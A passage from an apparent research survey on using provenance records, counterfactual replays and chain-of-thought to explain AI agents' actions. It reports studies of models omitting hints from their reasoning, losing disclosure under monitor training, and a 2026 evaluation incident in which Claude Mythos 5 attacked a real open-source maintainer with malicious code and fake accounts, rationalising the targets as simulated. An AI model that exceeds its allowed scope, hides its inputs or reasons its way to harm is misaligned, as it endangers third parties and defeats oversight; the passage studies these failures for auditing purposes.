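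The demonstration joins three runs of a gene-analysis task. The best-scoring run loads two datasets, filters and combines them, removes some of the genes and analyses the rest. The two lower-scoring runs make extra calls outside this path. An account of the task could include the steps that all the runs took and the points where the weaker ones departed, which no single trace contains. But three runs can't show that the extra calls caused the lower scores, since a run that was already going badly might make them to recover.

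Joining runs has the same drawback as grouping the retailer's activities, because the joined graph can contain a path that no single run took. A reader can detect this by carefully checking the saved list of runs behind each edge. The weights also affect which activities merge, and Wu and colleagues say they have not yet found a principled way to set them.

The traces in AgentTrails are closer to realistic agent behaviour than the scripted coding task, because they come from scientific agents with many tools, but the evidence so far is two worked demonstrations. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct dependencies by hand in ten traces, which would let them measure how many correct edges the program finds and how many incorrect ones it adds. They call the early results promising but have not finished the evaluation.

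### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may not accurately explain their actions. One example query for PROV-AGENT looks for the reasoning behind a decision by retrieving the model's response. The response is worth having, but it is another output of the same model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* classes any link taken from a stated rationale as "declared", the weakest of its grades, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

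Researchers measure such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public and collected 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. A language-model judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, so the reasoning left out the hint in about three cases out of ten. The best model acknowledged 89.9% of hints and the worst 39.7%, and the size of the model made little difference. A second method searched for telltale words first and used a panel of judges only for unclear cases. The two methods gave quite different results:

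| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, word search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer earlier | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a private database | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
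| All hints | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rate in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Nearly all of the reasoning texts mentioned the professor, but the judge classified only about half as relying on the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues from such disagreements that a single acknowledgement rate is not an objective property of a model. For an investigator, a mention alone may be enough, because it identifies an input worth examining, so the relevant omission rate is probably closer to the lower figure of 17%.

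The result also depends on which text the recorder saves. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases and found that in 55.4% of them the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. In another 11.8%, the model mentioned it in neither. A recorder that kept only answers would have lost the hint in about two thirds of the cases, compared with 12% for one that kept the reasoning. Some companies' models return only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

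More recent tests include stronger models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on up to 60 questions each that the model could already answer. They calculated

Δ is the share of questions on which the model followed the hint without saying so, minus the share on which it chose the hinted answer when given no hint.

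When a hint stated the answer outright, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. Δ fell close to zero for most models when they had to work out the hint, such as one that gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with A counting as 0. In that example, X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always reported doing so.

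This helps in deciding when to rely on the reasoning. If using an input takes several steps of calculation, the model will probably write them down, and the reasoning will show that the input mattered. If the input is simple, such as an address copied from a web page, the model can use it without mentioning it. But this pattern may not last. Most models also disclosed hints that they could have worked out silently, so the disclosure was partly a habit, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training against a monitor could remove it. They followed one family of models through training. At an early stage, the reasoning often included a statement that the model was giving in to the hint. At the next stage, it tended to contain a seemingly independent argument for the same answer.

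Planted hints make omissions easy to count, but they are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked for omissions without planting anything and found models whose reasoning left out important parts of a decision. However, Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, point out that not mentioning a hint doesn't by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful. They recommend further tests, such as corrupting the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

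Reasoning can also be incomplete and still drive what the agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested two small models as agents that move files, some of which were locked. With their own reasoning, the agents never moved the locked file. The researchers then replaced that reasoning with text written for a version of the task in which the same file was unlocked. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, although their history still showed the lock. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports a compatible result from a different setting, where agents carried out the decisions they stated but often drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning.

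Together these results suggest that what an agent writes just before acting is fairly good evidence of what it was about to do, but weaker evidence of what led to that action. Nearly all the omission rates come from exam questions rather than from agents at work, so a deployed ordering agent may leave out more or fewer than three inputs in ten.

A recorder can allow for this by marking any edge based on the agent's reasoning as "declared" and by saving the prompt. For example, the shop's agent might read a supplier's page that gives 400 as the minimum order, then attribute the purchase to rising demand. An investigator who followed that reasoning would check the sales figures, but could still find the supplier's page in the saved prompt.

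## Testing whether a recorded trigger was the reason

An investigator who finds the supplier's page in the saved prompt still has to show that the page led to the order for 400 boxes. A path in a provenance graph shows that information was available to the agent, or that the agent used it, but the agent might have done the same thing without it. This is the main objection to treating the graph as an explanation, and it also applies to a recorded trigger.

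The usual reply is to run a counterfactual test: change one recorded input, keep the others as they were, and see whether the action changes. If the agent's action is a = f(x₁, …, xₙ), then the input xᵢ made a difference, compared with an alternative xᵢ′, when

f(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ) ≠ a.

### Changing one input at a time

At 14:03 the retailer's scaling agent read a load of 91%, a threshold of 85%, the price list and the list of six machines, and added two machines. The backward walk returned the price list and the load reading side by side. Suppose the retailer keeps a copy of the agent and runs the 14:03 check again with altered inputs:

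| Input changed | New value | What the copy does |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Adds two machines |
| Price list | Prices 20% higher | Adds two machines |
| Load | 70% | Leaves the pool alone |
| Threshold | 95% | Leaves the pool alone |
| Threshold | 88% | Adds two machines |

The load and the threshold made a difference. Raising the listed prices by 20% did not, though a tenfold rise might have. The two threshold rows show why the question has to specify the alternative. A threshold of 85% made a difference compared with 95%, but not compared with 88%.

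The first row checks that the copy adds two machines when given the original inputs. If it didn't, the other rows would be worthless. The copy could fail this check, because at 14:25 the agent read a load above the threshold and added no machines. The agent's decisions must therefore depend on something besides these four inputs, perhaps a waiting period after each increase, and the copy needs that too.

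The result also depends on how far back the change goes. In the table, the threshold changes only for the 14:03 check. If the engineer had chosen 95% in March, the agent might never have added the sixth machine that morning. Demand that fills 91% of six machines is too much for five (0.91 × 6 = 5.46), so the agent would probably have had to add machines by 14:03 anyway. Judging the engineer's decision requires changing the threshold from March onward and simulating the months of operation that followed.

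### When either of two alarms would have been enough

Now suppose the retailer adds a second alarm, so that the agent adds two machines if the load is above the threshold or if pages take more than two seconds to appear. At 14:03 both conditions are true. If the tester only lowers the load to 70%, or only speeds up the pages, the agent still acts because the other alarm is on. By the simple test, neither alarm mattered, although the agent would have done nothing if both had been off. Engineers add backup alarms on purpose, so this problem is likely to be common in well-designed systems.

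The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that deals with such cases. In simplified form, let w be some setting of the other inputs. The actual value x is a cause of the action a if there is an alternative x′ and a setting w for which

f(x, w) = a and f(x′, w) ≠ a.

To test whether the load was a cause, let w be a setting in which pages appear quickly. The agent then adds machines when the load is high and does nothing when it is low, so the load counts as a cause. By the same argument, the slow pages also count as a cause. The full definition limits which settings a tester may choose, because otherwise a far-fetched setting could make almost any input count as a cause.

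Suppose the agent is changed to check the load first and look at page speed only if the load is normal. Every combination of inputs still produces the same action, so a test that compares only inputs and actions can't distinguish the two designs. But the provenance graph of the 14:03 check now has a "used" edge to the load reading and none to the page speed, which rules out the slow pages as the reason if the recording is complete.

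*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) extends formal tests of this kind to agents that plan several steps ahead. The method starts from a Markov decision process, a standard description of the states a system can be in, the actions available, the chance that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. It converts this description into a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable in terms of others. A tester can then change the facts of the current state, the rewards, the chances of moving between states, or the values the agent assigns to future states.

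This matters because an agent's action can have several kinds of reason. A planning version of the scaling agent might add machines because the load is high, because the retailer set a heavy penalty for slow pages, or because its model predicts a further rise. A record of triggers would probably contain only the first. To run these tests, however, the tester needs the agent's decision model, and exact tests require much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, so Nashed and colleagues also offer approximations. A language model doesn't come with a decision process that anyone could convert in this way.

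### Retracting an assumption from a plan

The researchers who adapted the planner SHOP3 found a cheaper way to handle redundancy, which does not rerun the planner at all. In *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, the software works out an "environment" E(m) for each action or belief m in a plan. The environment is a list of sets of assumptions, any one of which is enough to support m. The procedure is:

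1. Walk backward from the ends of the plan, such as its goals, until every node has an environment.
2. Where a node needs several things together, merge their assumptions into one set.
3. Where a node has alternative supports, keep a separate set for each.
4. When a user "refutes" a group of elements N, remove every set that contains any of them: E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}.
5. If no sets remain, at least one element of N was necessary for m, and m has lost its support.

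The example plan has the goal of sending back an image of a target. An aircraft and a ground rover can each do it, and only the rover's route depends on a terrain map. Both rely on the same source for the belief that the target is visible from a certain point. Write V for that source, F for the aircraft, R for the rover and T for the terrain map. In simplified form,

E(goal) = {{V, F}, {V, R, T}}.

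If the user refutes the terrain map, the first set and the goal remain. If the user refutes the aircraft, the second set remains. Refuting both, or V alone, removes both sets and the goal. The two alarms would have the environment {{load}, {page speed}}, which shows that each was sufficient and neither was necessary.

The software also uses the confidence of inputs to set the confidence of the elements that depend on them. An element that needs several inputs gets the lowest of their confidence values, and one with alternative supports gets the highest. In the example, the terrain map has a confidence of 0.20 and the elevation map 0.80, so an operator can see that the rover's route is the less certain one.

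A second example is more useful to an investigator because it exposes a weakness that two sources share. Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020), in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*, trace a claim that a fictional cargo ship had been in the United States. The ship's own transponder, a news article and a social media post all appear to support the claim. When the user refutes all self-reported data, the claim loses the transponder's support but keeps that of the article and the post. When the user also refutes the software that picks out names in text, no support is left, because that software had processed both the article and the post.

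These results depend on what the links mean. In a plan, a link from an action to a precondition records something the action requires. To apply the method to ordinary PROV records, Friedman and colleagues assume that an activity's outputs depend on all its inputs, so an output loses its support when any input does. The method would therefore treat every file the agent opened as one it needed. Refuting the price list would remove the support for the 14:03 check and the two new machines, even though the rerun showed that prices made no difference.

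It also assumes that every program in the system logs its work soundly, completely and at the right granularity. Friedman and colleagues warn that the refutations otherwise become unusable or, worse, misleading. For example, if the recorder missed one of a conclusion's three supports, the software might report that the conclusion was no longer supported when it still had a good basis.

Even with perfect records, the method finds only what would be left of the existing plan without the aircraft. A planner that had never had the aircraft might have found a third way to get the image, but the record contains only the plan that the planner returned, not the options it rejected. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* therefore lists "Why didn't you do something else?" and "Why can't you do that?" as out of scope. The paper adds that recording the planner's decision points might explain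 why it didn't choose some alternatives, but would still not give complete "what-if" explanations.

### Asking a simulator

To find out what an agent would have done instead, someone has to run it in the altered situation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnar, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model does this using a simulator and a few kinds of query. For example, it can simulate a vehicle taking a different action, or remove a vehicle and run the scene again. After several rounds, the model writes an explanation based on the results.

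Suppose a self-driving car slows at a junction with a van ahead and a cyclist on the left. A provenance graph would probably have edges from the slowdown to both. AXIS could remove each in turn and show that the car still slows without the cyclist but not without the van.

The researchers tested AXIS in ten driving scenarios with five language models. Compared with the baseline methods, it raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by at least 7.7% for all five models. For four of them, it also improved how accurately a reader could predict the vehicle's goal by 23%, while predictions of the vehicle's next action were about as accurate as before. Another language model read and judged the explanations, so these results don't show that people would benefit. AXIS can also miss a cause because of the queries it chooses. If it removes the van and the cyclist only one at a time, it won't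 detect that either was enough to make the car slow down.

### What the agent was aiming at

A counterfactual test can confirm that the high load triggered the increase without showing what the increase was for. The scaling agent may aim to keep pages fast, or only to keep the load figure below a number. At 14:03 both aims lead to the same action and the same graph. They lead to different actions only in other situations, such as when the load is high and pages are still fast.

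*Intention-Aware Policy Graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) estimates an agent's aims from many observed runs. Its policy graph summarises behaviour, like the event graph of the airborne base stations. Each node is a type of situation, and each edge gives the observed probability that the agent takes a certain action there and ends up in another situation. The analyst then lists possible desires, each defined as performing a certain action in a certain kind of situation. The agent's intention towards a desire is the probability that it will fulfil that desire from its current situation.

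One study used the cooking game Overcooked, in which players make and deliver soup. In an invented example, a cook is holding a full bowl. In 60% of the observed cases it delivers the soup at once, in 30% it steps aside into a situation from which it delivers half the time, and in the remaining 10% it never delivers. The score for its intention to deliver is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. An analyst who attributes an intention whenever the score exceeds 0.7 would explain the cook's next step by saying that it wants to deliver the soup. With a lower cut-off, the analyst can explain more of the cook's behaviour, but less reliably.

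A record of the triggers in one run doesn't give the probabilities needed to calculate this score. A high score also shows only that an outcome regularly follows the agent's actions. Every increase in the retailer's pool of machines raises the cloud bill, so if an analyst listed "raise the bill" as a desire, the scaling agent would score close to 1. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are plausible aims and which are side effects. A counterfactual test could help by checking whether the agent still adds machines when they are free.

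### A real attack, replayed with altered facts

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these distinctions matter with a language-model agent. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the incident on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems.

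In the worst run, the model turned from the simulated network to a real, unrelated software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

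AISI and Anthropic studied the saved transcripts and replayed parts of them, but neither describes using a provenance graph. A graph of the run could have listed what the model had read before it acted, including its own notes, in which it called the people it was targeting "personas". These notes suggest that the model attacked because it mistook real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

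During long tasks, the software around a model periodically replaces the conversation with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the model submitted its malicious code and corrected the passages that described real people as simulated. They then inserted as many as 16 clarifications. Some indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and others that the attack would not lead to the flag. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another model made up the replies from the internet, so nothing reached the real internet. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

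With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But the clarifications had no effect on what it did. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, where "continuing" includes preparing, attempting or completing a further harmful step. The true rate in that condition is very likely above 88%.

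The attack could therefore continue without the mistaken description. A direct prohibition made a large difference. When the investigators added a section to the summary that ruled the maintainer out of scope and told the model not to attack, the model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still troubling given the explicit order, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that such instructions would normally come from the user or the system's operator rather than from a summary.

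These replays began with the attack already under way and the model's plans written in the summary, so they are better evidence of what kept the attack going than of what started it. Anthropic's replays give more direct evidence of what started it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic resumed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 initiated the attack in 83% of runs. Three other models did so in 0% to 13% of runs under similar conditions. This difference suggests that much of the explanation lies inside the model, which a provenance graph represents as a single node.

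#### The reasons the model gave

When the investigators asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons to think the maintainer was not. Across the models, the investigators identified 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file.

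If these observations had led to the attack, the model's answers should have followed the evidence. To check this, the investigators asked Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn in the 25 runs with all the clarifications. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help its task. A separate model judged only the new evidence from the tools. That evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, was neutral in six, and supported a link in one.

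Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served the aim of completing the task. The pattern suggests that the attack led to the justifications more than the reverse. The aim is harder to establish, because some of the clarifications indicated that the attack would not reach the flag, and an agent simply pursuing the flag should have taken that into account. The researchers suspect that training favoured conclusions that let a model finish its task, but they had no access to the training process and describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

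Other models also showed the gap between answers and actions seen in Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

#### From one transcript to a hundred scenarios

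Replaying a single transcript can't show whether the behaviour depended on something peculiar to that run, so AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 0% to 8%.

Among the models that held back, Anthropic's Opus 5 and several others mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account. If those obstacles were the real reason, removing them would lead to more attacks, which makes GPT-5.5's rate of 0% less reassuring than it looks. The investigators did not test whether removing the obstacles had this effect.

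The agent could also recognise the simulations, a weakness that a copy of the scaling agent would not have. In its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, and the investigators left it out of their main analysis of the incident because it so often suspected a simulation. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models held back because the attack was wrong or because they suspected a test.

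## What an immature system leaves out of the record

A counterfactual test can change only recorded inputs. The investigators of the Mythos 5 attack had saved transcripts to edit, but many of the systems people want explained are immature. Their developers add components before adding the code that records them, rename events between releases and ship functions that only partly work, so the resulting explanations can be wrong even when they read well.

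### The wrong trigger

Suppose the shop connects its ordering agent to a new budgeting agent. The recorder captures the files the ordering agent opens and the orders it places, but not yet prompts or messages between agents. The budgeting agent asks for a year's supply of paper, and the ordering agent orders 400 boxes. The backward walk goes from the order to the stock report and ends at that morning's count. A template turns this path into "The ordering agent ordered 400 boxes after reading a stock report that listed four," which omits the budgeting agent's request.

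That sentence is true, but a manager will mistake the report for the trigger. The manager may then tighten the reorder rule, which was working, while the budgeting agent goes on to request a year's supply of toner.

A visible gap would have been safer. If the graph had a node for "message received at 06:58, sender and content not recorded", the explanation would look worse, but the manager would ask about the message. With the broken path, the account has a beginning, an end and a plausible reason, so nobody looks further. The graph doesn't show that an input is missing, because an order with one recorded input looks the same whether it had one input or two.

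Long chains are especially likely to have missing links. If a recorder captures each link with probability p, independently of the others, it captures a complete chain of k links with probability pᵏ. A recorder that captures 95% of links would leave about 40% of ten-link chains incomplete (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). In practice the gaps probably cluster around new components. IMPACT's hub listener also had gaps, but its developers knew where they were, whereas in an immature system the gaps move with each release.

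### Runs that no longer match

The account of the retailer's busy hour ended by comparing it with the same hour a week earlier, when the scaling agent made no changes. Suppose the developers had renamed the event "pool resized" to "capacity changed" between those two afternoons. A query for the new name would find this week's three changes but none from the week before, even if the agent had made some, so the account could end with the same comparison and be wrong.

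A difference in meaning is harder to notice when the field name stays the same, because the query still returns believable numbers. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) gives the example of counts of input tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads. OpenAI's count includes text cached from earlier calls, while Anthropic's leaves it out. An analyst who compared two agents on this field could conclude that one had read far less than the other when both had received the same prompt.

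Developers can reduce the problem by labeling every event with the version of the event definitions it uses and writing a translation between versions. However, a translation can't supply a detail that the older version never recorded.

### Questions about what didn't happen

A manager might ask why an ordering agent didn't use a cheaper supplier. The agent may never have found that supplier, a spending rule may have excluded it, or the agent may have compared the two and preferred the more expensive one. If the record contains only the order the agent placed, the manager can't tell which of these happened. Developers of a new system probably record actions first, because they need those to get the system working, and leave the rejected options for later.

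*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running language-model agents that records part of what is missing. For each call to a model, the software lists the stored items it considered for the prompt, whether it included each one, and why. Reasons for leaving an item out include a lack of permission and a lack of space. The manager can use this list to explain why the agent chose the other supplier if the software left out the cheaper supplier's price list for lack of space, but not if the model received the price list and still made that choice.

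A bug can also leave the same record as intended behavior. The scaling agent's inaction at 14:25 and 14:26 might have come from a waiting period, or from a bug that made the function for adding machines return without doing anything. If the template for such checks reads "the agent decided to keep eight machines", it presents the bug as a policy, and an engineer may spend a day looking for a waiting period that doesn't exist.

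Similarly, "The controller ended the phase because five detectors were jammed" would present the traffic controller's missing reset line as a judgement about traffic.

### Too little history

A scenario-based explanation often describes behaviour as typical or unusual, but a young system may not have enough history to support either description. Suppose the retailer has held three sales since it installed the scaling agent, and each time the agent added machines within five minutes of the email. If an agent does something in all of n comparable episodes, the true rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/n) at the usual 95% confidence level. This lower bound is 37% after three sales and 86% after twenty.

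Frequent releases leave little history for the current version. If an agent has handled twenty sales over ten releases, the current version may have handled only two of them. The developers can run more sales in a simulator, but then they also have to show that the agent behaves the same way there as in real sales.

### Working back from the questions

One way to avoid gaps is to decide what people will ask before deciding what to record. Huynh and colleagues do this in Explainability-by-Design, the method behind their explanations of credit card and school place decisions. For example, one requirement is that an applicant for a credit card should learn that the decision was automated and what main data it used. A legal expert supplies a sample explanation, which mentions a credit score from a credit referencing agency. An engineer then works backwards:

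1. Find the data that the sample sentences need in the organisation's description of its data flows.
2. Identify how each item leads to the decision, including the activities in between and who is responsible for them.
3. Draw these connections as provenance templates.
4. Fill in the templates with sample decisions and check that the resulting graphs contain everything the sentences need.
5. Write the queries and the explanation plans.

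The fourth step can expose a gap before the system makes any real decisions. The method can also prepare for some "why not" questions. Parents whose child doesn't get into their first-choice school want to know why, so the requirements can include that question and the engineer can record how the child ranked at that school.

The evaluation measured how much work the engineering took:

| | Credit cards | School places |
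|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Provenance templates | 11 | 7 |
| Person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Hours per sentence | 6.5 | 2 |

The credit card figures include some of the time spent building the shared explanation software, so Huynh and colleagues consider the school figures more representative. They estimated the times from the dates of the first and last saved changes and the share of time each engineer spent on the project. Three of the paper's authors did the engineering, and they simulated the decisions with fictitious data because the real data were personal. The figures leave out the work of drawing up the requirements and connecting the software to a live decision system, which could easily take longer than writing the sentences.

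The researchers also interviewed eight people from the credit agency and four from a school admissions team, who were very positive about the explanations. These were people from the organisations that would give the explanations, not the applicants or parents who would receive them.

Even with the questions fixed in advance, the engineers went through 13 rounds of revision. Some rounds were necessary because the templates had never captured data needed for a sentence in the explanation. In a simulation, the engineers can run the decisions again, but a bank that finds such a gap a year after launch can't recover the missing data. It could still repair a badly drawn template, because the software stores the logged data and builds the graph only when someone asks for an explanation.

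The method also needs a complete, current description of the data flows, which an immature system may not have. It therefore suits an established credit-scoring process better than an agent that gets a new tool every week.

### Checking for missing evidence

A program can look for signs of damage in finished graphs by checking that every edge joins the right types of node, that no activity uses an entity before another activity has generated it, and that every order has an activity that produced it. Huynh and colleagues suggest tools that would check whether a decision's graph is fully connected and whether each explanation plan refers only to data that its query returns.

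The graph of the 400-box order would pass all of these checks, because PROV permits partial records. The program needs information from outside the graph to discover the missing message, such as the budgeting agent's own list of sent messages. A rule that every order above 100 boxes must have a recorded trigger would also help, because the program could then detect that this order has none.

Agent libOS applies rules of this kind to operations that affect the outside world. Each type of operation has a contract that lists the kinds of evidence its record must contain, and the software reports any that are missing. If the shop's agent ran on it, a purchase would go roughly like this:

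1. Before contacting the supplier, the software saves a record of what it is about to do.
2. It checks the agent's permissions again and sends the order.
3. It classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.
4. It links the outcome to the original intention, the permission and an audit record.

If the program crashes after sending the order but before receiving a reply, the record contains an intention with an unknown outcome. The software doesn't treat the missing reply as proof that nothing happened, and it doesn't automatically resend the order. The same procedure could have shown what happened at 14:25, because a failed request for more machines would have left a saved intention and a failed outcome, whereas a choice to wait would have left neither.

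Zhang tested the system on 33 scripted tasks that included 119 actions with effects, and reported an average audit completeness of 100%. Audit completeness is the share of performed actions with a matching audit record, and a task with no performed actions counts as complete. The system also passed all six cases in its main crash test. Because the tasks followed scripts, these results show that the recording works in situations the designer anticipated, but not how often it would miss something when an agent chooses its own actions.

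A completeness check can also detect missing evidence only if that evidence is on its list. If nobody had listed messages from other agents as required evidence, the record of the 400-box order would count as complete without them. Some actions can bypass the detailed record. For example, the software records specific Git operations (Git is a tool for managing file versions), but an agent with permission to run other programs could use one of them to call Git directly.

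Zhang adds that a complete record doesn't prove that an action was safe or that the model reasoned correctly, and that the links show how records are connected, not what caused what. An operator can also replace old content with a summary, and later with a hash (a short code computed from the content), while keeping the links. An investigator might then find every link around a suspicious email but not be able to read the email itself.

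### Formats that are still changing

Checks like these would be easier to share if different systems recorded the same things under the same names. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, the June 2026 survey, lists a unified trace format among the field's open problems. It found no benchmark among the 71 works it reviewed that tests the complete chain of provenance. It also compared descriptions of recording systems, and none mentioned a safeguard that would reveal later changes to a trace. The reviewers may have missed exceptions, because they expanded their selection from 15 starting works and no second person independently checked how they coded the works.

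More detailed logs can't replace counterfactual tests. The survey therefore recommends that developers of an auditable agent log each step and spend the rest of the budget on replay and on people who can judge whether the evidence supported the action.

PROV itself has no specific terms for prompts or tool calls. The most prominent attempt to standardise such terms comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. Its conventions for generative AI name details such as the model, the tool and the number of tokens. According to the notice that replaced OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has moved them to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and found no official release there by 21 August. In early December, Holloran reported that everything in the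 repository was still marked "Development", which means names can change.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI have changed before. Greptime (2026) lists the revisions, including version 1.37, which replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, existing tools were to keep using the older form unless the user chose the new one. Two programs could therefore both follow the conventions and record the same model call with different field names.

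Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, compared the available tools in May 2026 in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*. Some tools replaced the standard names with their own, while Spring AI used the right names but sent every number as text. A mismatched name produces a zero on the monitoring screen without an error message, and a single non-compliant layer breaks the trace of the whole run. Groves recommends inspecting the raw records before trusting a product's claim to be compatible.

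The default settings may make an agent's action harder to explain than the names do. Holloran notes that the conventions leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments unless a developer chooses to record them, partly because they can contain personal data and take up a lot of space. If a supplier's page had led the shop's agent to order 400 boxes, the default record would show the model call but not the page's text.

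Someone also has to write and maintain recording code for each new agent framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes this as substantial work and reports tests in which AI agents do much of it. A tool called Weaver checks the records that the new code produces, and engineers review the code. Automating the work this way could shorten the time a new component goes unrecorded, but checking existing records won't reveal an operation that produced none.

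The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the systems operate. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this requirement to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

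## Studies of people who read the explanations

An explanation built from a complete record helps only if the reader draws the right conclusions from it. An operator who understands the scaling agent's 14:03 change can name the load and the threshold as the reasons for it. An operator who can also predict the agent knows what it would do at a load of 84%, and one who can correct it knows which setting to change. Researchers can check these answers against the facts, but satisfaction and trust describe how the reader feels, and a reader can trust an agent that is about to make a mistake.

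### Readers of provenance graphs and text

Much of the work on provenance-based explanation has not been tested on readers. Cunningham and colleagues wanted their narratives to support understanding and trust, but they presented a demonstration without participants. They used a deliberately simple example in which a changed intelligence report led the system to reassess one aircraft's task. Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2021) had a similar aim in *Provenance as a Substrate for Human Sensemaking and Explanation of Machine Collaborators*. In 2020, Friedman and colleagues had demonstrated their methods on worked examples, such as the claim about the cargo ship, rather than on readers. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) built an online demonstrator that explains loan decisions, described in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*.

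In *Provenance for the People*, Bachour, Wetzel and colleagues (2015) analysed how 490 people played an online game that involved reading PROV graphs. The players worked for a fictional Ministry of Provenance and looked for contradictions in its records. One graph linked a driver, a police officer, an offence and a charge, and the player had to notice that the offence and the charge gave different car registration numbers. Players completed about 13,000 graph tasks, took 1 minute 46 seconds on average and got 96.6% right. Of the 41 who answered a questionnaire, 68% had never heard of provenance before.

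Newcomers can evidently read a small graph, but this task provides little evidence of how well graphs explain an agent's actions. Many players found PROV's backward-pointing arrows confusing and ignored the arrowheads. They could still spot a mismatched number because they only had to see that two nodes were connected, but someone tracing what triggered an action also needs the direction. Many players quit early, probably including those who struggled most, and nobody received the same records as plain text for comparison.

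In *The Domain Agnostic Generation of Natural Language Explanations from Provenance Graphs*, Richardson (2018) studied how people rate sentences that software generates from PROV graphs. To make the sentences more natural, the software took verbs from the nodes' identifiers, so an activity labelled "illustrate" produced "Derek illustrated chart 1 from composition." Participants rated these sentences above those of earlier methods for grammar, fluency and comprehensibility, and preferred them 56.4% of the time. In a further study, participants found paragraphs in chronological order more logical than paragraphs in reverse order.

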